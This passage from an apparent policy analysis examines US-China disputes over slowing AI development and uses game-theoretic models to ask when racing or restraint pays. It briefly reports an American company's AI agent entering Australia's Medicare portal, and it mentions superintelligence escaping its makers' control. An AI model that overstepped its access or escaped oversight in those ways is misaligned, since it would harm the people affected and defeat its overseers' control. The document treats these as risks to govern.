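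Two weeks after the post, Amodei's essay gave Chinese critics much more to object to. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that, besides calling for a slower pace, he asked Washington to keep powerful AI chips and chipmaking machines from China, and to act against smugglers and against Chinese firms that use foreign data centres remotely. He expected these measures, if governments and companies carried them out well, to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*. *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), from the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网), reports two more of his conditions, that any agreement with China would need strict verification and that, for the near term, a global slowdown would have to protect the lead of the United States and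 its allies.

The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its true aims included shutting China out of global AI governance, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. China Daily, the government's main English-language newspaper, called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to the Trivium China Podcast, which is produced by a firm that advises businesses on Chinese policy. As quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, China Daily compared the executives who backed pacing to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list, and said they wanted to blunt China's advance, win favourable policies at home and keep investors excited about American AI.

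Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global AI governance and serve nobody's interest, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He asked all parties to promote open and inclusive development. His quoted remarks don't mention the pace of development, but many American commentators took them as a refusal to slow down, which may well be Beijing's position.

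Some Chinese experts focused on Anthropic's commercial motives. Xiao Qian, vice-dean of Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua, told the Global Times that cheap Chinese open models threaten Anthropic's business and that Amodei wants restrictions to protect it. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said companies benefit from portraying AI as dangerous, because governments then treat them as strategic infrastructure and investors value them more highly.

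Anthropic has a commercial interest in weaker Chinese competitors, which is a reason to examine its proposals closely. But not all of its proposals target China. The outside evaluators that Anthropic agreed to admit will inspect Anthropic and will place no burden on Chinese companies. The chip restrictions do target China, as Amodei openly says. The Chinese charge of containment is therefore well founded for the chip restrictions, but that does not show that Amodei's safety concerns are a pretext.

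President Trump attacked calls for a slowdown for the opposite reason, describing them as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He was concerned about American companies slowing down, whereas Beijing objected to the restrictions on China, which it expected to benefit the United States.

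### Why chips and distillation make the suspicion credible

Thorbecke points out that the United States has cited national security to justify blacklists and export controls against Chinese companies, so officials in Beijing fear that it will use AI safety in the same way. An American official who can call a chip sale a security threat could also call a capable Chinese model a safety threat and ask for limits on it.

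The November rule on Chinese use of American chips in third countries would have given a Chinese official who already saw safety talks as a cover for containment more reason to think so. The rule came only days after Bessent's speech and is close to what Amodei had asked for in an essay two months earlier, though there is no evidence that the essay led to it.

The dispute over distillation raises the same problem. In April the White House accused China of stealing intellectual property from American AI laboratories "on an industrial scale", and China's Foreign Ministry said there was no evidence, according to *China urges US to abandon bias following AI IP claims* (Zhou, 2026). A few days before Amodei's essay, the FBI and two other American agencies said that Chinese developers had made "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of models such as Claude and GPT. China's commerce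 ministry answered that many AI companies use distillation and that the United States wanted a "monopoly of the AI industry", KPBS reported.

Developers do commonly distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones. But the Americans object to companies training on a competitor's model without permission, and the ministry didn't address that. Still, distillation helps companies with few chips catch up, so a ban would hurt Chinese developers most. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at Trivium, says Beijing accepts that AI is risky but not that China's own progress is the problem. Her firm says Chinese critics now also argue that banning distillation is an unfair trading practice.

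Chip controls may also make China less willing to slow down. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) argues that Chinese companies have limited computing power and have progressed more slowly, so they think AI that rapidly improves itself is still a long way off. Chinese policymakers seem to agree. They have little reason to accept a pause for an emergency they don't expect soon, especially while their companies are trying to close the gap. If Chan is right, the chip controls that protect the American lead also weaken China's interest in an agreement on the most extreme risks.

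### What Beijing proposes instead

China has its own plans for international cooperation, which give a larger role to the United Nations and to developing countries. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 covers infrastructure, data, technical standards and help for poorer countries. The plan also calls for "a widely recognized safety governance framework", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements compiled by MIRI, an American research institute that wants a halt to superintelligence. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which began a year after the plan, gave China a permanent forum for this agenda.

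*Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that Xi called for a "symphony of global cooperation" at the Shanghai conference that month. Chinese officials present the programme as a public good. People's Daily's *China advances global AI governance in a comprehensive manner* (2026) contrasts AI as a tool for "monopoly and competition" with AI that benefits all of humanity, and places China on the side of sharing. This claim has some substance. A country that cannot afford to train a frontier model can download a Chinese one and adapt it, and China has one vote in the UN General Assembly, like every other member.

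The programme could also be a bid for influence over the rules. In *China's AI Strategy*, the scholar Di Dongsheng urges Beijing to use subsidies, financial support and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. He likens the spread of open models to Mao's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside". His advice is not government policy, but Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, writes in her introduction to the essay that China has already begun to gain influence through open technology and low prices.

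*What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, a September 2025 essay in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, argues that defining the risks of AI has become a contest between states. It says that American talk of existential risk makes Silicon Valley companies indispensable, and that European talk of ethics extends Europe's expertise in regulation. It treats China's phrase "global public good" in the same way, as a narrative that challenges Western dominance.

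Beijing may want both to share AI and to gain from sharing it, much as Washington wants both safe AI and American standards. A better test of Beijing's proposals is what they would require of Chinese companies. Thorbecke cites the research group Concordia AI, which found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety results with any release over the past year. If the new organisation got the other five to report theirs, foreigners would benefit whatever Beijing's motives, but if it mainly helped Chinese companies find customers, the critics would have a stronger case.

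It is also unclear what Beijing means by safety. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), a newsletter from an American group that focuses on technological competition. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk. He began with political security, including fabricated videos of leaders that could set off unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, among other remedies, but not slower development. Lee also asks whose control Xi means when he speaks of "human control".

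An agreement on "AI safety" that covered political content could therefore commit other countries to helping with censorship. Negotiators could avoid this by naming specific dangers, such as loss of control or biological weapons. Lee reports that the Chinese internet regulator's latest framework recognises both, although the researchers who work on them have much less power than the security and industrial ministries. Interest in these risks is growing. Concordia found that the number of Chinese papers on frontier safety published each month rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. By December, Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argued that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern.

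### The countries left out of the room

Other governments have no seat in the September dialogue, although an accident in either country could affect them. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an Indian commentary, says the two leading AI powers have "built a private room for themselves". It accepts that their channel may reduce the risk of miscalculation between them, but warns that a dialogue about stability could turn into an effort to set rules for everyone.

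It also objects on practical grounds that there is no agreed definition of an AI incident, whereas the Cold War hotline of 1963 worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like. If Washington and Beijing settle a definition between themselves, they will choose one that suits their own fears, and it might not cover a break-in at a foreign health agency. The commentary therefore urges India to help define "incident" and "capability threshold" now, before the two powers settle the terms without other countries.

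Australia's experience supports the complaint about exclusion. Australia would not have learned through a line between Washington and Beijing that an American company's agent had entered the Medicare portal. Competition between the two powers also harms other countries. The November chip rule, for example, was aimed at China but also covers shipments to countries such as Singapore and Brazil.

Twenty-two political leaders made their own proposal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on 21 September, three days before Trump and Xi met in Washington. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched it. The signatories represent twenty countries and the European Commission. Most are European, but leaders or foreign ministers from Australia, Canada, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Türkiye,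 Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates also signed. Anthony Albanese's office had learned of the Medicare intrusion only two days before the launch.

The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They ask UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

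The statement covers all four levels of coordination, from shared expertise to the possibility of binding limits, and goes well beyond what Washington and Beijing agreed that week. But Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out that it is not binding, creates no agency and does not define the thresholds. It is also unclear who would make the testing mandatory, since most frontier developers are based in countries whose leaders did not sign.

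Neither the United States nor China signed the declaration. Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea didn't sign either, so it doesn't represent every country outside the two powers. The American absence is unsurprising given the administration's opposition to global governance of AI. China's is more surprising, because its own 2023 initiative supported UN talks on an institution to govern AI. Beijing may have disliked the references to verification and capability thresholds, or may have preferred a forum it had founded. The declaration remains open, so China could still sign.

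India's position shows why the countries outside the two powers do not form a bloc. According to the Tribune, India has consistently argued that governance must not freeze the gap in capability between nations. It has stayed out of China's organisation, partly from mutual distrust, but belongs to an American-led initiative on technology supply chains. The declaration includes a promise, meant to address India's concern, not to widen the gap in access to AI's benefits. A ceiling on frontier models would make that promise harder to keep if it also applied to countries without such models.

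The duopoly objection is strongest against the two powers setting rules for everyone. It is a weaker reason for them not to talk at all, because they control most of the companies that could cause the accidents and can agree on some things faster than 193 governments can. They could share incident reports with affected countries without letting those countries negotiate every message. Washington and Beijing are also unlikely to write joint rules for the world soon, because they disagree about open models and export controls.

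### What each side would need to see

The American and Chinese suspicions are similar enough to compare directly. Yuyuan Tantian stated some of the Chinese conditions below, and most of the other entries are inferences from the critics' arguments.

| Point in dispute | What American critics would need to see | What Chinese critics would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Motives | Chinese advisers disclose their state ties, and Beijing asks the same restraint of its own companies | American companies accept safety costs without asking for new restrictions on China |
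| Equal burdens | A reliable way to catch secret Chinese development | Proof that American companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules |
| Chips and distillation | An end to smuggling and unauthorised distillation | A jointly drawn line between security threats and competition |
| Authority over the rules | No foreign or UN body with power over American companies | An equal seat when governments write the standards |

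Equal burdens look the most promising, because both sides want evidence that the other will accept the same rules. Chan notes that government testing before release is already compulsory for most new public models in China but voluntary in the United States. Meeting the Chinese condition would probably require domestic regulation that many American critics oppose. Beijing began the official dialogue before the condition was met, so the condition may have been a bargaining position, or Beijing may not yet regard the talks as "substantive".

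China and the United States are closer on the question of authority than their language suggests. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, describes Beijing as wanting an equal place in setting standards, and Washington objects to rules that others impose on it. In The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" for China, which resembles Kratsios's defense of American self-determination. An agreement that both governments negotiate and either can leave would respect both positions, though it could not satisfy Americans who want their country to set the standards alone.

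No such compromise exists over which country leads in AI. Americans who will slow development only if the United States stays ahead are asking China to accept second place, and Chinese critics regard that request as proof that the United States wants to contain China. Verification would help establish whether China was keeping its promises, but it wouldn't give China a reason to promise to stay behind.

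The incident channel avoids this problem because both countries can use it without giving up their ambitions. Either could still respond to an incident in a way that confirmed the other's fears. Trivium warns that after a major security incident China might close itself off rather than share what happened, as it says China did with Covid-19. The United States could treat a Chinese admission as grounds for new export controls. If Beijing promptly reported a serious accident and Washington responded without punishing China, critics in each country would have better evidence of the other's good faith.

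## Is competition over AI zero-sum?

Only one country can be first in AI, so the contest for first place is zero-sum. But a government that also wants to avoid a catastrophe may gain from an agreement, even with a rival it distrusts. Critics of cooperation often treat the whole competition as zero-sum and conclude that no agreement with China could benefit the United States. That follows only if both governments care about nothing but rank. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to work out when a government would gain from an agreement.

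### Zero-sum games, prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts

In a zero-sum game, the players' gains and losses cancel out. When friends play poker, every pound one of them wins comes from another. The payoffs can also add up to a number other than zero, as long as the total is the same whatever the players do. Two players in such a game have nothing to negotiate about, because any change that helps one hurts the other.

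The prisoner's dilemma is not a zero-sum game. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) tells the standard story, which goes back to work at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. They would gain from a pact to stay silent, but each would have a reason to break it.

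In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will help and the rabbit if not. Each therefore has reason to keep a pact to hunt the stag if they expect the other to keep it. Some writers call this game a trust dilemma or a coordination game.

Game theorists call a combination of choices a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. The prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, in which both players betray each other. In the stag hunt, the hunters may settle on both hunting the stag or both hunting rabbits, because each outcome is an equilibrium.

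People who call AI a race may have any of three games in mind. If it is zero-sum, a treaty is pointless. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, a treaty would help both sides but needs penalties for cheating. If it is a stag hunt, the two sides mainly need to convince each other that they will comply.

### How the chance of catastrophe changes the game

An example with invented payoffs can show how one game turns into another. Two states each choose to restrain their AI development or to race. If no catastrophe happens, each gets 5 if both make the same choice, but if only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. If a catastrophe happens, both get −20, whatever they chose. The probability of catastrophe is zero if both restrain, q1 if one races, and q2 if both race.

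If q1 is 5 per cent, a state that races alone has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 20 = 6.6. The same method gives the other expected payoffs in the table. Mutual restraint is worth 5 to each state in every row.

| q1 | q2 | Racing alone | Restraining alone | Both racing (each) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 8 | 2 | 5 | Zero-sum in effect |
| 5% | 10% | 6.6 | 0.9 | 2.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
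| 15% | 20% | 3.8 | −1.3 | 0 | Stag hunt |
| 15% | 30% | 3.8 | −1.3 | −2.5 | Restraint is always best |

With no chance of catastrophe, the two states' payoffs add up to 10 in every outcome. Both states race, and each gets 5, the same as if neither had raced. When the chances of catastrophe are 5 and 10 per cent, each state still does better by racing, whatever its rival does, but when both race, each gets 2.5 instead of 5.

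If the danger is 15 per cent when one state races and 20 per cent when both do, a state should do whatever it expects its rival to do. Holding back has a payoff of 5, against 3.8 for racing, if the rival holds back, but −1.3, against 0 for racing, if the rival races. A state should therefore hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 52 per cent likely to do so. If the danger rises to 30 per cent when both race, the second racer adds so much danger that a state should hold back even if its rival does not.

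Racing against a restrained rival is worse for a state than mutual restraint when q1 exceeds 3/28, or about 11 per cent. The numerator is the state's gain from winning rather than restraining together (8 minus 5). The denominator is that gain plus the 25 it would lose in a catastrophe (5 down to −20). *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, derives the same rule from a similar model. The threshold is 10 per cent if the loss from catastrophe is nine times the gain from winning, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times the gain.

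Only the risk, q, differs between the rows of the table; the prizes stay the same. Disagreement over whether AI is a zero-sum race is therefore partly disagreement over q. President Trump, who has called the danger a hoax, would choose the top row. Max Tegmark, who puts the chance of disaster from unregulated development well above 20 per cent, would choose a row near the bottom. They could disagree about a treaty even if they agreed about everything China wants.

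The payoffs also matter. Suppose that being left behind means subjugation, so that a state that holds back alone gets −20 instead of −1.3 in the stag hunt. The threshold for q1 stays the same, but the state now needs to be 94 per cent sure that its rival will hold back too, up from 52 per cent. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes an opponent of a pause, Hunter Ash, who argues that making a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same action, so a state that kept its promise could not retaliate against one that broke it. He concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". That figure is right only if doom is no worse than winning is good, but his point about retaliation explains why a state might demand near-certainty about its rival before it stops.

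### Cooperation while both sides race

Most of what Washington and Beijing are discussing falls outside the choice between racing and restraint. Neither has agreed to any restraint, but a channel for communicating about incidents could still make their race less dangerous. If the channel cuts the risk when both race from 10 per cent to 8 per cent, each state's expected payoff rises from 2.5 to 3, so both gain even though they are still competing.

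Safety work can encourage states to race. If it reduced the risks from 15 and 20 per cent to 5 and 10 per cent, it would turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. Two states that were already racing would be better off than before, but two that were holding back would have a new reason to race, and if both did, each one's payoff would fall from 5 to 2.5. This is a reason to combine safety work with some agreement on how fast to build powerful models, if both governments ever want one.

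The example also assumes that both governments know the risks and agree on them. If one accepts the figures in the 5 and 10 per cent row and the other accepts those in the 15 and 20 per cent row, the first will race, and the second will too if it realises this. So whichever of the Chinese and American governments is more worried about AI could still refuse to stop.

Speed may also be valuable because it would bring medicines and other benefits sooner. If both states would rather race together than hold back together, game theorists call the game Deadlock, and a treaty to slow down would leave both worse off. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) starts from such a game. In each round, two players each get a payoff of 2 if both choose unsafe development and 1 if both choose safety. But the unsafe players build up a risk of losing everything. Over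 the whole race, two players who always choose safety can expect 59 each, and two who never do can each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss. Once the risk of loss exceeds about 13 per cent, both would have done better by always choosing safety.

### When a government cares about the gap

A government may refuse an agreement that would benefit it because the agreement would benefit its rival more. Political scientists call this a concern for relative gains. Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that this concern limits cooperation even between states that would keep their promises. In his formula, a state values an outcome at its own payoff minus k times the amount by which its partner's payoff exceeds its own. The value of k is zero for a state that ignores this gap and higher for a state that worries about it more.

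Suppose an exchange of testing methods was worth 1 to the United States and 3 to China, and an American government gave the gap between those gains a weight of k. The exchange would be worth 1 − 2k to that government. It would accept if k were below 0.5 and refuse if k were higher, even though the methods made Americans safer. The government could also ask for something in return that narrowed the gap.

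In the stag hunt above, racing alone puts a state 5.1 ahead of its rival on average, so when k is above about 0.24, racing alone is more attractive than mutual restraint. The game then becomes a prisoner's dilemma again, even though the risk is the same. Critics who stress the lead could therefore accept a high estimate of the danger and still expect both countries to race.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models an AI arms race in which each country's security equals its own AI capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times its opponent's capability. Making AI safer slows the growth of capability, so a country that does this alone becomes less secure, and both countries end up with less safety than would be best for the world. This conclusion follows from the assumptions, but security in the model depends only on capability, with no term for a catastrophe. The model therefore explains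 why a government that views security this way would race, but doesn't show that racing would be wise.

A government that cared only about the gap between its own country and its rival would consider a catastrophe that ruined both equally no worse than a peaceful tie, because the gap would be zero either way. Very few leaders can really think like this. Most presumably care about both the gap and their own country's losses, and the dispute is over how much weight each deserves.

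How much a state worries about a rival's gains should depend on what the rival can do with them. The United States has more reason to worry about helping China with hacking than about sharing a better method for containing a runaway agent, because China could use the hacking ability against it. Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that relative gains obstruct cooperation most when only two states matter. When there are many, a state that refuses to cooperate with one partner may fall behind all the others that do. The frontier of AI is close to Snidal's two-state case, which supports the critics of coordination. The market for everyday AI is further from it, because companies and governments in many countries buy and adapt the models.

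### Two governments that both want only to be safe

A race can start even if neither government wants to dominate the other. Robert Jervis's 1978 article "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" explained how one state's efforts to protect itself can make another less safe. The second state responds in kind, and both may end up less secure than before. Jervis expected the problem to be worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. If defence has the advantage and looks different from attack, a state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours.

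AI for hacking is hard to classify in this way. The model in Brian Mast's example could find security flaws in Chinese software as easily as in American software. American officials might sincerely want it for defence, but Chinese officials would have to prepare for its use in an attack.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that a government can count planes and missiles but can measure AI only imprecisely. Two states may therefore disagree about which is stronger, and both may enter a war expecting to win. A state may also not know that hackers have compromised its systems. AI that could find submarines or stop missiles would threaten a country's ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack, and even a mistaken fear of this could make leaders quick to strike in a crisis.

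This part of Rendall and colleagues' case is disputed. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They also acknowledge that advanced AI might reduce misjudgements and help states monitor arms agreements. The three risks of racing in their title are that a rival wins, that the race leads to war, and that people lose control of what they build. They add that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint could prompt China to start racing.

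### What happens when racers know who is ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI works safely equals the team's chosen safety level, and if the AI does not work safely, it causes a disaster.

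A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, the first team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards the winner. At an enmity of 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster, and at 0, a team doesn't care who wins. The teams' capabilities are random, and the wider the range of capabilities, the less a team can gain by cutting safety.

In the model, giving teams more information about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the formulas give a risk of zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own. The risk is 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. A team that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety to stay in front. Halving the enmity reduces the last two figures to 19 and 23 per cent. With five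 teams at full enmity, the risk is at least 60 per cent whatever they know.

This affects what rivals should tell each other. If American and Chinese evaluators published exact comparisons of their best unreleased models, they might show that the race was closer than either government had thought. Incident reports are less likely to reveal this. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. The teams in their model choose safety levels separately and cannot make a deal, so the model shows the danger of knowing a rival's strength but not the benefit of knowing that the rival has kept a promise.

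### Why the published models disagree

Abraham, Kavner and Moon model a race between two countries to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The first to succeed gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. If only one accelerates, the other has a chance x of succeeding first, where x is less than half.

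The gain from accelerating against a slower rival is (0.5 − x) × (A − B). If that gain is greater than the shared cost, c, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they face a coordination game. For example, with A at 10, B at 2 and x at 25 per cent, the gain is 2. A shared cost of 1 then produces a prisoner's dilemma, while a shared cost of 3 gives each country a reason to keep to the baseline if the other does.

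*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that greater danger does not deter players from racing. In its model, a catastrophe harms every player equally, so the harm cancels out when a player decides whether to race. Greater danger only enlarges what the paper calls the "suicide region", the conditions under which rational players race even though the expected result is a loss.

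The RAND formulas help to explain the disagreement. If the rival is already accelerating, both countries incur c whether or not the second one accelerates too, so c cancels out and accelerating is always the better reply. If the rival is keeping to the baseline, a country can avoid c by doing the same, which gives it a reason for restraint. Fear of catastrophe can therefore help to keep both countries at the baseline, but in this model it cannot make either one stop first once both are accelerating.

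That last result depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. If it adds a lot, as in the bottom row of the earlier table, each country has a reason to stop even if the other keeps racing. The game can also become chicken, in which each side wants to race only if the other gives way. With a q1 of 5 per cent and a q2 of 20 per cent, racing alone is worth 6.6, but racing against a rival who also races is worth 0, less than the 0.9 from restraining alone. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic in their model, but acknowledge that the game would change if two racers caused more danger than one.

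In a second version of their model, the countries choose a pace repeatedly until AGI arrives. The longer they expect this to take, the more they care about their earnings in the meantime. If the baseline pace brings higher earnings during those years, perhaps because it causes fewer accidents, they can sustain restraint by threatening to accelerate permanently after any violation. If AGI seems very close, the threat no longer deters violations. Another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also finds that including cumulative risks in its model could create conditions for cooperation.

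In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a race in which one country can be ahead. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if the racer wins, and calculate how bad the catastrophe would have to be for each side to prefer pausing. For equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty, their formulas rule out a pause if catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the two sides face a stag hunt, in which each prefers to pause only if the other does. Above 8.9 times, each side pauses whatever the other does.

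A large lead changes this. If the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both countries move at the same pace, and catastrophe is between roughly 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, the leader pauses and the country behind races. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". The leader has little to gain by taking risks because it is likely to win anyway, while the follower has little chance unless it cuts corners. This supports the American critics' suspicion that China might use a pause to catch up.

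The model also makes a moratorium look more attractive by assuming that when both countries pause, one still eventually wins and the leader keeps its original odds. This describes an equal slowdown. A government worried about its lead would find a ceiling on both countries' progress much harder to accept.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, citing public statements, the first safety summits and the new safety institutes. Most of that evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, before the later summits and the renamed institutes moved away from the word "safety". Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The mathematics can be correct regardless of the authors' hopes, but their argument that a moratorium is becoming more likely depends on how governments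 behave.

### Does a decisive weapon make racing rational?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the main assumptions behind the race to superintelligence: that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. If so, a rival has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds, perhaps with hackers or a limited strike on data centres. A system able to defeat a superpower's military could also destroy its owner if it escaped control, and a small group in charge of such a system could overthrow its own country's democracy.

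Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer not to build artificial superintelligence as long as the other did not. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than about an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too. They therefore think an agreement could work even if the checks on it were far from perfect.

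In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government whose priority is survival would build superintelligence, but would stop if it came to believe that the chance of China building it was below 10 per cent. The choice depends on what the United States believes about China's plans, and evidence about those plans is scarce.

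They distinguish a crash project for superintelligence from a general lead in AI, and their argument applies only to the first. They doubt that states could agree on arms control for AI as a whole, because armies and businesses use much the same systems and inspectors would learn too much. A person can therefore accept their case against a superintelligence race and still want American companies to sell better models than Chinese companies do.

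### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using threats of sabotage to discourage an AI race. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could secretly degrade a training run, openly attack the computers or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres.

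Rivals would have a reason to disrupt a state's AI project whether it seemed likely to succeed or to escape its makers' control, since either result would threaten them. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that something like this situation already exists, because AI projects are easy to disrupt. To keep it stable, they want governments to state in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of those data centres to avoid panic. They also want states to keep competing in AI while cooperating to keep dangerous systems from terrorists.

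In the prisoner's dilemma above, racing alone is worth 6.6 and mutual restraint is worth 5. If sabotage would leave the racer with 3, a 45 per cent chance of sabotage would be enough to make racing worse than mutual restraint. This deterrent doesn't require either state to trust the other's promises, which should appeal to critics who think China would break its own.

But the calculation leaves out the chance that sabotage starts a war. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that if states learned to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only threat left. In a later paper with Rendall, they doubt that cyberattacks would reliably stop a project, and they find it hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. They think such an attack could become plausible if the rival's AI was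 visibly improving itself very fast. But if the threat is believable only in the final weeks, it may come too late to deter anyone.

The threat works only if governments can also tell an attempt at domination from ordinary progress. Chinese or American officials could mistake a large data centre in the other country for such an attempt. Talks about what each side would regard as a threat would help, so even this strategy requires some cooperation.

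*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make itself less vulnerable, through a more resilient AI industry and better defences against AI-equipped enemies, rather than try to win the race or slow it. In the games above, this would reduce how much a state loses by coming second. A government with less to lose from second place would need less assurance before agreeing to restraint, and would also be safer if no agreement were reached.

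### If the lead itself buys safety

The best reply to the case for restraint is that a developer with a large lead has room to be careful. The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this. In it, when everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity towards its rivals, up to a maximum of 100 per cent. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 20 per cent, and a lead of 0.8 gives 80 per cent. Below the maximum, anything that narrows the lead therefore makes the leader less careful.

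Restraint can then increase the danger it was meant to reduce. Suppose that a race with a clear leader carries a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe and a neck-and-neck race carries 20 per cent. If the leader agrees to wait, the follower catches up. There is no catastrophe while the agreement lasts, but if it collapses, the two race neck and neck. The agreement therefore raises the overall risk if it has more than a 25 per cent chance of collapsing.

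Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks such a collapse is likely. In a 2024 passage quoted in the LessWrong essay, he calls arms control around superintelligence "extremely unstable" if the race is tight, because "breakout" would be too easy. A state that secretly resumed work for a few months might gain an irreversible advantage.

Like other arguments based on the lead, this one is mainly an argument against a ceiling. It also depends heavily on the 25 per cent figure, which is invented. If a level race were only twice as dangerous as one with a clear leader, an agreement would reduce the risk as long as it was more likely to hold than to collapse.

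A large lead also has dangers. Katzke and Futerman note that a rival that thinks it can still win has less reason to attack than one that expects to lose permanently. A lead that gives American engineers time for safety work could therefore also persuade China to sabotage the project or go to war. Spies could also erase the lead by stealing the model, leaving the United States in the close race it wanted to avoid.

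The American lead over China may also not be the one that matters. In the model, the leader's caution depends on its distance from the second-best team, whichever country that team is in. If OpenAI and Anthropic are each other's closest rivals, a seven-month lead over China doesn't give either company seven months to work on safety, unless the companies or their government agree on how to use the time.

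## Can rivals share safety work and check each other's promises?

In a stag hunt, a government will hold back if it expects its rival to do the same, so it needs a way to find out what the rival is doing. Critics of cooperation suspect that sharing safety research also teaches a rival how to build stronger models, and that nobody could check a promise to limit development. Whether they are right depends heavily on what the two countries share and what they promise.

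### What a rival learns from shared research

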